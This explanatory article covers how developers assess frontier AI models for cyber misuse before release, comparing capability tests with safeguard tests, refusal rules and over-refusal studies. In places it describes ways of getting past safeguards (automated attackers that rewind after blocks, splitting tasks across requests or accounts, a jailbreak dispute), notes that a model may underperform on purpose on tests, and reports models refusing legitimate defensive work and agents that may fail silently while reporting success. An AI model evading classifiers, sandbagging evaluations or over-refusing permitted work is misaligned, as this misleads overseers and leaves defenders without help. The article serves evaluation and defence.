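# What a safety assessment before releasing a frontier AI model should cover: cyber refusals, clear safeguards, audit logs and staged access

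## What a pre-release safety assessment is and what it decides

A pre-release safety assessment is the set of tests and checks a developer runs on an AI model to decide whether to release it. Developers mainly assess frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The tests cover several kinds of serious harm, including help with biological and chemical weapons. They also cover cyber misuse, which means using the model to break into computer systems or write malicious software. In 2026, that risk strongly influenced how developers released the most capable models to the public.

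After the assessment, the developer can release the model to everyone, release it with restrictions on what it will do or who may use it, delay it until better protections exist, or withhold it. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, used most of these options within a few months. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, under a programme named Project Glasswing. It hoped to offer the same level of capability to all its users eventually, once its safeguards (measures that limit misuse of a model) were strong enough to prevent misuse reliably. On June 9 Anthropic announced that its safeguards had reached that point and released Claude Fable 5 to the general public. For ordinary users, the April decision amounted to a delay of about two months. The delay ended because the safeguards had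 improved, not because the new model was less capable; it was at least as capable as the one Anthropic had held back.

A developer can also decide to withhold the model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who believe the gap between AI power and human control is widening dangerously fast.

### What the model can do, and what a user can get from it

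The release decision depends on both what the model can do with its safeguards off and what a user can get from it with them on.

Answering the first question is called capability assessment. In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes three common methods. A developer can compare the new model with an older one that it has already judged safe. It can test for particular skills that experts regard as bottlenecks, steps where most would-be attackers now get stuck. Or it can simulate a large part of an attack, with and without the model, and measure how much the model helps.

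The second question, whether the protections work, needs its own tests because a capability score doesn't measure this. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), developers often run cyber tests before they apply any safety measures, to find the model's maximum ability; after they add safeguards, to see how much the safeguards reduce it; and as close to release as possible, since late training can change the model.

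Anthropic's June release shows the difference between the two questions. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together, and they share the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to vetted partners.

For the first question, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model at release, gives results for Mythos 5. In one test, Anthropic gave the model a collection of crashes from the Firefox 147 browser and told it to build a working exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to make a program carry out an attacker's instructions. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts, or 88.4%, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview and 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, until then the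 most capable Claude model open to everyone. The task was easier than a real attack on a browser because Anthropic ran the target without Firefox's process sandbox and some of its other defences. Still, a rise from 8.8% to 88.4% on the same test is hard to dismiss. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested early versions, judged the model capable of attacking small company networks with weak security once it had a foothold inside them, though nobody was defending the institute's test networks.

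Even with "safeguards off", Mythos 5 is still trained to decline harmful requests, so a low score on a capability test might mean that the model refused, or even that it underperformed on purpose. For some of its biological tests, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version, from which it had removed the harmlessness safeguards. This problem has little effect on the Firefox result, because a model that succeeds 88% of the time is not refusing often.

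For the second question, Anthropic looked at Fable 5. One set of tests used ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Anthropic ran ten sessions on each vulnerability, and Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of the 410 sessions, though only after 27 turns on average. On most interfaces, Opus 4.8 then answers the flagged request instead of Fable 5. Anthropic therefore concluded that Fable 5 gives no uplift over Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Uplift is how much further a model takes an attacker than the tools they already have.

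That conclusion is a comparison with a model already on the market, and it holds only when the safeguards trigger. Nobody in the benchmark sessions was trying to bypass them, but Anthropic also tested them with an automated attacker that had up to 400 turns and could rewind after each block. The attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of mostly simple offensive tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards.

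If Anthropic had tested only Mythos 5, it would have had good reason to keep the model from the public, but no way of telling whether the new safeguards changed the risk. If it had tested only Fable 5, it would have seen a model about as good at hacking as Opus 4.8 and missed how much an attacker could gain by getting around the safeguards. The capability result indicates how much is at stake if a safeguard fails, and the safeguard result helps show how likely that is.

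The first answer can also change what a developer requires of the second. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September versions, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of the 250 Firefox attempts (98.0%). Citing the increased cyber capability, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1. A safety margin is the range of probably harmless requests that a developer deliberately sets its safeguards to block. Fable 5.1's safeguards were more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5, which had built working exploits in only 52.4% of the same Firefox attempts. However, they stopped fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5's safeguards did at launch, and they let users look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic kept the two-version arrangement in November, when its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again presented one underlying model, with Fable for everyone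 and Mythos for organisations that apply for access.

### Why cyber misuse is hard to block

Finding a weakness in a program is an early step in both attacking and repairing it. Tasks and skills that serve attackers and defenders alike are called dual use, and much of cybersecurity fits that description. Two people may send a model the same code and the same question, one to patch a server and the other to break into it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a developer often needs information from outside the request to tell them apart, such as who is asking and what kind of system is the target.

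Blocking all dual-use cyber work keeps it from defenders as well as attackers. Anthropic accepted some of this tradeoff with Fable 5, whose safeguards cover dual-use activities as well as plainly offensive ones. It directed professionals who need such help to Opus 4.8 through a verification programme. Fable 5's safeguards, including those for biology and chemistry, together triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic acknowledged that some of the requests they caught were harmless. Letting more requests through is also dangerous because cyberattacks can be profitable, and Anthropic expects people who could profit from them to put real effort into defeating the safeguards.

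Developers respond with several layers of protection. The innermost is refusal training, in which the developer shows the model examples of good behaviour, such as declining to write ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay), and then rewards it for safer answers. This changes how the model behaves but leaves the underlying ability in place. A jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards) or further training on harmful examples can bring that ability back out.

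Classifiers are automated systems, separate from the model, that check whether a request or an answer is harmful and can block it. Some analyze text, while others, known as probes, analyze the model's internal activity as it works. An attacker may try to evade them by splitting a malicious task into harmless-looking pieces, or by spreading the pieces over several accounts.

Access limits control who can use which capabilities, for instance by admitting only vetted security professionals. They depend on the vetting. People can fake credentials, and a legitimate organisation can have a dishonest employee. Strict requirements may also exclude small firms that lack the staff to meet them, even though the tool would help those firms defend themselves.

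Monitoring means looking for patterns in a user's requests over time. A user who asks many questions within an hour, each about a more specific attack technique than the last, may reveal harmful intent even if no single question would trigger a classifier. Human review of these patterns is slow, and it raises privacy problems when the user turns out to be a researcher doing ordinary work.

Refusal training is part of the model. The other three layers belong to the deployed system, which includes the model and everything the developer has put around it. Users interact with this whole system. The Frontier Model Forum describes two kinds of safeguard test: tests of individual components and tests of all the components working together. The second kind can expose weaknesses even when each component works correctly on its own.

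### From refusal scores to capability thresholds

Until about 2023, the safety evidence for a new language model often consisted mainly of a refusal rate. Testers wrote a fixed set of harmful prompts and measured the share that the model refused. Developers still run these tests, which are useful for detecting when a model has become more likely to comply with harmful requests.

The June release shows how much broad prompt sets can miss. Anthropic sent both versions of its model harmful prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Fable 5, with its classifiers active, gave a harmless response 96.94% of the time, and Mythos 5 did so 97.09% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Yet Anthropic considered one version fit for everybody and the other fit only for vetted partners. The test probably missed the difference in risk because broad prompt sets consist largely of openly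 harmful requests, which refusal training already handles, whereas much of the cyber risk lies in technical work that looks legitimate.

In 2023, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy. In such a policy, a developer publishes in advance which capabilities it would consider dangerous and what it will do if a model has them. The first company piloted one in September 2023. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by December 2025.

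Most of these policies rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place. OpenAI's policy, for example, bars the release of a model that reaches its "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" threshold, it requires safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. All twelve policies describe safeguards for deployed models, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine, and conditions for halting a deployment also in nine.

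For cyber risk, the Frontier Model Forum says its members are converging on two thresholds. A model would cross the first by significantly helping people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second by carrying out a whole attack without human help. Developers still have to judge when a model has crossed the first threshold, because companies describe uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" without an agreed way to measure it.

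A threshold does not always determine which safeguards a model gets. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers but added the new safeguards anyway because of the model's test results. That was probably the right decision, given the Firefox figures, but it depended on the company's willingness to do more than the tier required.

### The items to examine

For cyber misuse, an assessment that takes both questions seriously has to look at the following:

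- The written rules on which cyber requests to block, because without them testers cannot tell a safeguard that failed from one that worked as intended.
- Refusals of harmful requests and of legitimate ones, since a model can fail by helping an attacker and can also fail by over-refusal, which means turning away someone with a proper reason to ask.
- The handling of flagged requests, where the danger is that a user receives a weaker model's answer, or none at all, and does not know why.
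- Resistance to deliberate attack, as safeguards that stop ordinary test prompts may give way to a skilled person, and a universal jailbreak would unblock a whole class of harmful tasks at once.
- Audit logs, data retention and monitoring, without which an attack spread over many requests can go unnoticed and investigators have no protected record to examine afterwards.
- Incident response, which limits how long a broken safeguard stays broken; Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, describes how Fable 5 returned on a new classifier after a jailbreak had prompted US export controls.
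- Staged access, which gives different users different levels of capability and widens access step by step, so that a mistake does not reach everyone on the first day.
- Outside checks and the rule for turning results into a decision, which guard against a developer that grades its own work generously or explains away a bad result because the launch date is close.

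## Stating clearly which cyber requests are blocked

A refusal rate shows how often a model declined, but not whether it should have. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) told eight models to find and exploit security flaws planted in web pages. The models ran as agents, so they could use tools and work through many steps on their own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every time when the pages were bare dummies, harmless to attack, that carried the addresses of real websites. It never refused when the flaws appeared inside realistic government, healthcare, power grid and transport websites, which Jones and colleagues think an agent should always refuse to attack.

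Neither number means much until someone has written down which requests the model should decline. A reader who saw only the 100% figure might think Sonnet 4.5 is unusually safe.

Safeguard clarity is the degree to which a written rule settles that in advance. A clear rule passes three tests:

- Two people who apply it independently sort the same request the same way.
- Users can tell what the developer allows.
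- Outside testers who get an answer out of the model can tell whether the safeguard failed or worked as intended.

The jailbreak that led to US export controls on Fable 5 in June 2026 started a dispute about whether a safeguard had failed. Willison (2026) relays security specialist Kate Moussouris's account that researchers got Fable 5 to fix code after it had refused to review code for security issues. Willison agreed with Moussouris that calling this a jailbreak was absurd, since coding models exist to fix bugs and security holes are the most important bugs. Anthropic did not publish a detailed list of what Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block until July, after the dispute had started.

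### Anthropic's four categories

In that list, Anthropic sorted cyber requests into four categories and described what it wanted the classifiers to do with each.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, data-wiping programs, sabotage of power or water systems, evading security software, sending stolen data out of a network | Block everything |
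| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, moving from machine to machine inside a network, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find, testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
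| Benign use | Secure coding, patching known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it, education | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

Security skills can help both attackers and defenders, so Anthropic compares how much each side gains. Ransomware helps attackers far more than defenders. Writing an exploit is harder to classify, because professionals do it every day to prove that a flaw is real. In Anthropic's view, the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in who is doing the work and under what authorization, and Fable 5's classifiers can't establish either.

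Most readers would agree that requests for ransomware should be blocked and requests to patch a known flaw allowed, but the boundaries between categories are less clear. For instance, Anthropic counts reverse engineering of malware as benign but prohibits modifying or debugging it. An analyst who alters a captured sample so that it will run in a laboratory is both reverse engineering and modifying it.

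Anthropic has also defined "prohibited" in two ways. Its help page for users, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, applies the word to activities with "little to no legitimate defensive application". In the July list for Fable 5, Anthropic prohibits some techniques that it acknowledges defenders regularly use, such as evading detection, because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks. That may well be the right decision, but a reader who relied on the help page would probably have classed those techniques as high-risk dual use.

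Someone who wants to scan a public server can find that activity listed in the low-risk category and still not know whether Fable 5 will help. The classifiers also block more than Anthropic's terms forbid. According to Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". Yet Helton recounts in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, blocked a security practitioner's work, the error message described the request as one that "appears to violate our Usage Policy".

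The July list is an improvement for outside testers, partly because Anthropic also names what the cyber classifiers don't cover. Cheating in games, solving captchas and scams that involve no malware are outside their scope, although other classifiers may catch some of these. A tester who gets Fable 5 to help with a captcha hasn't broken a cyber safeguard. Anthropic warns that the intended behaviour may change, so testers also need to know which version of the list applied on the day of the test.

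### Source code and compiled programs

One such change came in September with Fable 5.1. Under the July rules, whether Fable 5 should look for a vulnerability depended on how hard it was for other models to find. Anthropic now lets every Fable 5.1 user look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write, but blocks the same work on binaries, the compiled, machine-readable programs that users run.

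The reasoning is again about who gains more. A company defending its own software has the source code, while an outside attacker often has only the binary. Tenable, a security company with early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, tested the model for more than 500 hours and found it far more powerful when it could read the full source. *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, Tenable's account of the work, calls source code access "the defender's asymmetric advantage". Tenable sells security products, but its finding matches what one would expect.

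The distinction isn't perfect, because attackers can read open-source code as easily as defenders can. Anthropic also acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to examine a binary. For example, a hospital that buys software without its source code might want to check it before installing it.

Even so, the new rule is much clearer than the old one, because two readers will nearly always agree on whether a file is source code or a compiled program. Under the old rule, they might disagree on whether another model could have found the flaw, and would need to run other models to find out.

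Anthropic's capability tests also suggest that the change helps attackers less than it might seem to. In a test on about 830 entry points into open-source projects, Mythos 5.1 found at least a crash in 78.7% of trials, while Claude Opus 5, which was already available to everyone, did so in 79.4%. But Mythos 5.1 went on to take control of the program on 17 targets, compared with only 4 for Opus 5. If that pattern holds elsewhere, most of the added danger comes from writing exploits, which Fable 5.1's safeguards still aim to block. However, the scores don't show whether Mythos 5.1 finds subtler flaws than Opus 5, and subtle flaws were what worried Anthropic in July.

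### Intent, content and authorization

A developer can base a refusal on what the user claims to want, what the request technically involves, or whether the user can prove they have permission.

Stated intent is the weakest of these grounds, because an attacker can lie about it. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) asked three frontier models to search a company's cloud storage for files that seemed to hold passwords, download them, and delete the last day's activity logs. The models refused after one introduction to the request and complied after another, although the requested actions were identical.

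Models may even assume good intentions that the user never claimed. In the hardest part of their test, Jones and colleagues asked agents to plan security assessments of real websites, without asking them to attack anything. When the researchers later asked the agents why they had helped, 69% of the explanations cited defensive purposes, though the prompt had not mentioned defence.

A stated bad intention is usually believable, since few people falsely claim to be criminals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which loosens safeguards for vetted security professionals, prohibits "any request with stated malicious intent" at every level of access. This rule barely hinders defenders, but it probably doesn't stop many attackers either, because they can leave out their intent.

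Linder and colleagues, most of them at the company Irregular, therefore propose to ignore stated intent and rate the content of the request. They worked with security experts, who wrote example requests, rated them, and then looked for pairs with the same ratings that seemed to deserve different answers. Each such pair led them to refine the scales. They ended up with five:

- **Offensive action contribution** is the share of an attack that the model would carry out. Checking code for unused imports contributes nothing, and looking for common vulnerabilities contributes a little. Writing exploits for them is a meaningful contribution, and also finding targets and running the exploits comes close to a full attack.
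- **Offensive risk** is the harm to expect if the user is an attacker, from negligible to catastrophic.
- **Technical complexity** is the expertise that the answer would supply, from that of a novice to that of someone with ten or more years in the field.
- **Defensive benefit** is how much the answer could improve somebody's security.
- **Expected frequency for legitimate users** is how often defenders make such requests in their normal work.

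Contribution and complexity together indicate how much the model would raise an attacker's chance of success, and risk indicates how much harm a successful attack would do. Benefit and frequency indicate what defenders lose when the model refuses.

Linder and colleagues' ratings can distinguish between requests that widely used catalogues of attack techniques put in the same class. For example, the catalogues group together a request to make software start automatically on a Windows computer and a request to do the same on a Cisco network device. Linder and colleagues rate the Windows request as low risk, quite common and within reach of a junior specialist. They rate the Cisco request as medium risk, quite uncommon and requiring an expert, partly because such devices have weaker means of detecting intruders.

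A developer still has to choose how much risk to accept, because the ratings alone don't determine which requests to refuse. Linder and colleagues apply three example policies to nine combinations of ratings. The most permissive policy refuses one of the nine, a stricter one refuses four, and the strictest refuses eight. A model that follows its policy perfectly could therefore refuse 11%, 44% or 89% of the same requests, depending on the policy. The strictest policy refuses a request to review and improve the security settings of a company's internet domain. This seems plainly wrong, and Linder and colleagues agree that the policy would block many useful defensive requests.

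The experts disagreed only slightly when rating how much a request contributes to an attack. They found frequency highly subjective because each had worked in different organisations, so Linder and colleagues recommend basing that rating on data about real requests. The framework cannot yet produce the ratings automatically, and they did not test it as a working safeguard, so it is better evidence about how to write a rule than about how well one would work.

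Rating requests one at a time also does little to stop an attacker who splits a task across several requests. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, as an example.

Authorization is the most important ground for judging requests in professional security work, because an attack that a tester is paid to carry out would be a crime without the owner's permission. Jones and colleagues argue that an AI agent can't reliably verify this permission. Some models in their test requested documents as proof, but anybody could forge them.

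Jones and colleagues suggest that an agent should instead examine the target before deciding whether to help. They sort targets into three colours. Red targets are government, healthcare, power grid and transport systems, which an agent should never attack. Green targets are obvious practice systems, where it should always help. All other targets are yellow, and the decision depends on context. By their own account, most security work is currently yellow, so the scheme gives no clear answer for most of it.

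The eight models fell far short of this standard. On the realistic red targets, six of them refused 5% of the time or less. GPT-5.2 refused most often, at 62%, but usually without having looked at the target first. The agent examined the site and then refused in only 18 of the 800 runs. When Jones and colleagues showed the models what they had seen of the real websites in the planning test, most models usually recognised the sites as real, but nearly all had gone ahead anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on the researchers' measure of usefulness, which multiplies success on the dummy pages by the share of requests accepted, but mainly because it rarely refused. Developers have since released several generations of newer models, and these scores are weak evidence of how those would perform.

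OpenAI bases its rules on intent and authorization. In one set of terms from 2026, OpenAI lists forms of "Cyber Abuse", such as credential theft and malware, and then exempts education, research and authorized testing, as long as the work doesn't enable real-world harm, target live systems without authorization, or give "actionable assistance for abuse". In a shorter and more recent version, OpenAI treats dual-use work as abuse if the user has malicious intent, lacks proper authorization or exceeds it. This is close to how a lawyer would draw the line, but it gives a tester little to go on because the text of a request seldom reveals the user's intent or authorization.

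In practice, OpenAI also restricts requests by their content. It describes ordinary access to its models as suitable for secure code review and patching, and reserves exploit development for organisations it has approved. The public version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September 2026 model, refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Anthropic does much the same with Fable. Whether a model refuses an unknown user therefore depends mostly on the content of the request, though proof of authorization can later change the outcome.

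According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra to be able to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. This is a sensible defence, but it makes it harder to describe what Astra refuses, because two people can send the same request and get different answers. An outside tester who doesn't know the status of the test account can't be sure which rule applied.

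### Three hard cases

Jones and colleagues describe a case in which a user claimed to be a Wikipedia security engineer and asked Claude Code to test a login page. Claude Code refused because it could not verify the claim. They consider the refusal appropriate if the user is malicious, but warn that agents that refuse all tests on live systems will quickly become useless to professionals.

It is better to check authorization outside the conversation, especially because Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. A small testing firm without the usual accreditations can apply to Anthropic's verification programme with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent client reference, test report or statement of work. Most of this evidence shows that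 the firm is genuine, but not that a client has agreed to a particular test. The rule for freelancers is clear but harsh. Anthropic doesn't give penetration testing access to anyone who applies as an individual, even with a signed contract, and OpenAI likewise reserves that access for organisations.

A student's capture-the-flag exercise is harder to classify. In these contests, players break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. Jones and colleagues class servers built for these contests as green. Anthropic's July list, however, classes education as benign and exploit development as high-risk dual use. A capture-the-flag exercise is often both, and the list has no rule for which category takes priority, so careful readers would disagree about whether Fable 5 will help or block the request.

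An agent could settle many of these cases by looking at the target, since a practice server is usually easy to recognise, but a chatbot that sees only pasted code can't. Models can also mistake a real target for a practice one. Jones and colleagues saw Gemini models search for a flag on what appeared to be real websites, apparently because they were so used to these contests. Verification doesn't help the student much either, because neither company offers individuals access for exploit development, and OpenAI accepts only applicants aged 18 or over. The simplest remedy would be for developers to name capture-the-flag exercises in their lists and state what evidence makes one acceptable.

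The last case is a request whose harm depends on what other models can already do. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it that month would have given attackers something valuable, assuming no other tool could find it. Exactly the same model behavior would give them nothing today, because every scanner detects the vulnerability.

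Comparing a model with what other models can already do is a good way to think about harm, but it makes for an awkward rule. A user would have to know what every rival model can find, and a jailbreak that counts as a failure in March might not count as one in June. Developers might also use each other's releases to justify looser rules, because once one company releases a model that finds a certain kind of flaw, the others can treat that ability as widely available. Distinguishing source code from binaries avoids much of this difficulty for vulnerability finding. A developer that keeps a rule that depends on other models could publish which models it compares against and the date of the comparison, so that an outside tester can repeat it.

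## Measuring refusals of harmful requests and of legitimate ones

Once a developer has written down which cyber requests to block, testers can count how often its system follows the rule. They have to count two kinds of mistake, because a model that declined everything would score perfectly on harmful requests and be useless to everyone else. Most published figures are versions of four rates:

- **Refusal rate** = harmful requests that the model declines ÷ all harmful requests in the test
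- **Over-refusal rate** = legitimate requests that the model declines ÷ all legitimate requests in the test
- **Recall** = harmful examples that the classifier flags ÷ all harmful examples in the test
- **False positive rate** = legitimate requests that the classifier flags ÷ all legitimate requests in the test

Refusal and over-refusal rates describe the model's behaviour. Recall and the false positive rate describe the classifier, which can block a request that the model would have answered. When a user gets no help, the developer needs to know whether the model or the classifier was responsible, because retraining the model will not fix a badly tuned classifier.

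Evaluators have to sort requests into harmful and legitimate before they can calculate these rates, and how they sort them can change the result. In its September system card, Anthropic describes false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". Read literally, this excludes legitimate requests that fall inside the safety margin, which the classifier is designed to block. A deliberate block hinders a defender as much as an accidental one, so counting every legitimate request the classifier flags better measures how much safeguards hinder legitimate users.

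### The model without its classifiers

Anthropic tested how its models handle cyber requests as agents in Claude Code. It used 61 malicious prompts for things like malware, code to flood a website with traffic, and software to monitor someone without their consent. Another 61 prompts covered dual-use or benign tasks, such as running network reconnaissance tools, testing websites for vulnerabilities, and analysing the output of a penetration test. Each model had the standard Claude Code tools and system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places ahead of the user's request). Anthropic ran every prompt ten times, for 1,220 runs per model, without the additional safeguards that may protect the released product.

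| Model | Malicious runs refused | Dual-use and benign runs helped with |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% |

The second column is necessary because Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 have the same refusal rate, but Sonnet 5 failed to help in about 19 of the 610 legitimate runs and Mythos 5 in about 6. Opus 5 is more willing to help with both malicious and legitimate requests. Compared with Mythos 5.1, it let through about 41 more malicious runs and failed to help in about 8 fewer legitimate ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much damage each model could do when it helps, and Opus 5 is much weaker than Mythos 5.1 at writing exploits.

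Mythos 5.1 did not refuse about 59 of the 610 malicious runs, or roughly one in ten. That is a lot for prompts that break Anthropic's rules, and a good reason not to rely on refusal training alone.

The 98.4% figure is based on a different rule from the one for ordinary users of Fable 5.1. In this test, Anthropic wants the model to help test a website for vulnerabilities, but its July list includes penetration testing among the activities that Fable's classifiers should block for the general public. Helping with a request could therefore count as a success in the test of the model, even if blocking the same request would count as correct in a test of the classifier.

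Refusal rates also vary with the kind of work. Anthropic gave its models 112 harmful tasks to carry out on a computer, through the screen or the command line. The tasks covered surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. Of the four models, Opus 5 refused least often in Claude Code but most often on these tasks, at 93.75%, compared with 85.71% for both Mythos models and 84.68% for Sonnet 5.

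### How much error a refusal rate carries

Anthropic gives no error bars for the Claude Code results, and a reader who wants to work them out has to decide what counts as one observation. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the measured rate and n is the number of independent observations. For Mythos 5.1's refusal rate, p is 0.903. If all 610 runs are independent, the margin is about 2.35 percentage points, and the true rate probably lies between 88% and 93%. If only the 61 prompts are independent, the margin is about 7.4 points, and the range stretches from 83% to 98%.

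Ten runs of one prompt give less information than single runs of ten prompts, because a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. The correlation ρ between runs of the same prompt is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. With ten runs per prompt, the effective number of observations is 610 ÷ (1 + 9ρ), which is between 61 and 610. At ρ = 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the 610 runs give as much information as about 111 independent ones, and the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points.

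Which margin to use also depends on the question. If the question is only how the model behaves on these 61 prompts, the prompts can be treated as fixed, and the repeated runs are very informative. A release decision concerns the malicious requests people will send after release, so the choice of prompts matters a great deal. Even a margin of 7.4 points is probably too narrow, because the formula assumes a random sample of such requests, which no test author has. A model that recognises a test may also refuse more often than it would in ordinary use.

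Comparisons between models have the same problem. Opus 5's refusal rate is 6.7 percentage points below Mythos 5.1's. If every run is independent, the margin of error on that difference is about 3.8 points, so the gap looks real. If only the prompts are independent, the margin is about 11.9 points, and the gap could be chance. Both models answered the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt would probably be more precise. Anthropic could make this possible without revealing the prompts by publishing how many of the ten runs each model refused for each prompt. The gap between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 is about two runs out of 610, which is too small to show a difference between them.

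Results for each prompt would also help in judging the danger, because different patterns of refusal can produce the same average. The 59 runs that Mythos 5.1 didn't refuse might come from about six prompts that it almost never refuses. Most attackers would then gain nothing by trying again, but a few would succeed immediately. Or each of the 61 prompts might have the same 9.7% chance of getting through. An attacker who sent one malicious prompt ten times would then get past the refusal at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.903^10, or about 64%. The error bar is smallest when the runs are independent, which is also when retrying helps attackers most.

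A perfect score also needs an error bar. Suppose a model refuses all 200 harmful requests in a test. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures in 200 independent trials would be (1 − p)^200, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%. The result is therefore still compatible with a failure rate of about 1.5%, or 1,500 failures in every 100,000 harmful requests. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit. If the 200 trials were 20 prompts run ten times each, and repeated runs always agreed, the limit would rise to about 14%.

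### What defenders experienced

Test prompts written to look legitimate may be easier to recognise as legitimate than those defenders write under pressure. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used 2,390 real single-turn conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a sanctioned exercise, so every refusal was an over-refusal.

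The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of its requests, GPT-4o 10.2%, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model whose weights anyone can download, 6.6%. The rates differed even more by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (changing settings to make a computer harder to attack), even though this is among the most defensive kinds of security work. They refused 34.3% of requests about malware analysis, 22.7% about vulnerability assessment, 18.9% about incident response and none about log analysis.

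The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of the others. Campbell and colleagues call such vocabulary the dominant predictor of refusal. However, their percentages imply that only about 5% of the conversations contained these words, and that about 250 of the 291 refusals happened in conversations without them. Predicting refusals from such words and claims of authorization alone worked little better than chance, while embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a whole prompt, worked much better. The models seem to have reacted to a prompt's general resemblance to harmful requests, of which the alarming words are only a small part.

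The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students claimed to have permission, with a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team", and 11.6% of the rest. Students might have mentioned permission mainly when they were asking for something risky, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that the claim itself led to refusals. Campbell and colleagues also rewrote the refused requests to remove the claim, and the refusal rate on the same set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence because the tasks stayed the same, although some of the drop may come from giving refused requests a second chance. They also report a 50% refusal rate for requests with both alarming words and a claim of permission, but by the same arithmetic as before, that figure rests on only about ten conversations.

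Their count of refusals includes outright refusals, answers that recommend consulting a professional, and generic advice that avoids actionable detail. They identified all three mainly by searching for typical phrases. A stricter definition would give lower refusal rates.

The three models also date from 2024, so the percentages from the competition are a poor guide to current models. Mythos 5.1 helped with 98.4% of legitimate runs in Claude Code and accepts claims of authorization more readily than Opus 5, so the effect of claiming permission may well have reversed. The method is still good, and few developers can claim a better source of legitimate requests. Campbell and colleagues also point out that over-refusal may be worse for autonomous agents. Unlike a student, who can rephrase a refused question, an agent may fail silently and leave a system exposed while reporting that the job is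 done.

### Results with the classifiers on

On broad tests, over-refusal by the model itself has nearly disappeared. Anthropic's broad prompt set also includes harmless questions on sensitive subjects, and Fable 5.1, tested without a system prompt or the additional safeguards, refused none of them. Users of the Fable models have still complained about blocked requests. When Fable 5 came out in June, Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security group, wrote that it rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* also relays security veteran Matt Suiche's report that the phrase "write secure code" was enough to trigger the safeguards. Both complaints are anecdotes, but Anthropic had warned that the safeguards were stricter than ideal. Tests that leave out the safeguard classifiers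 cannot detect this kind of over-refusal.

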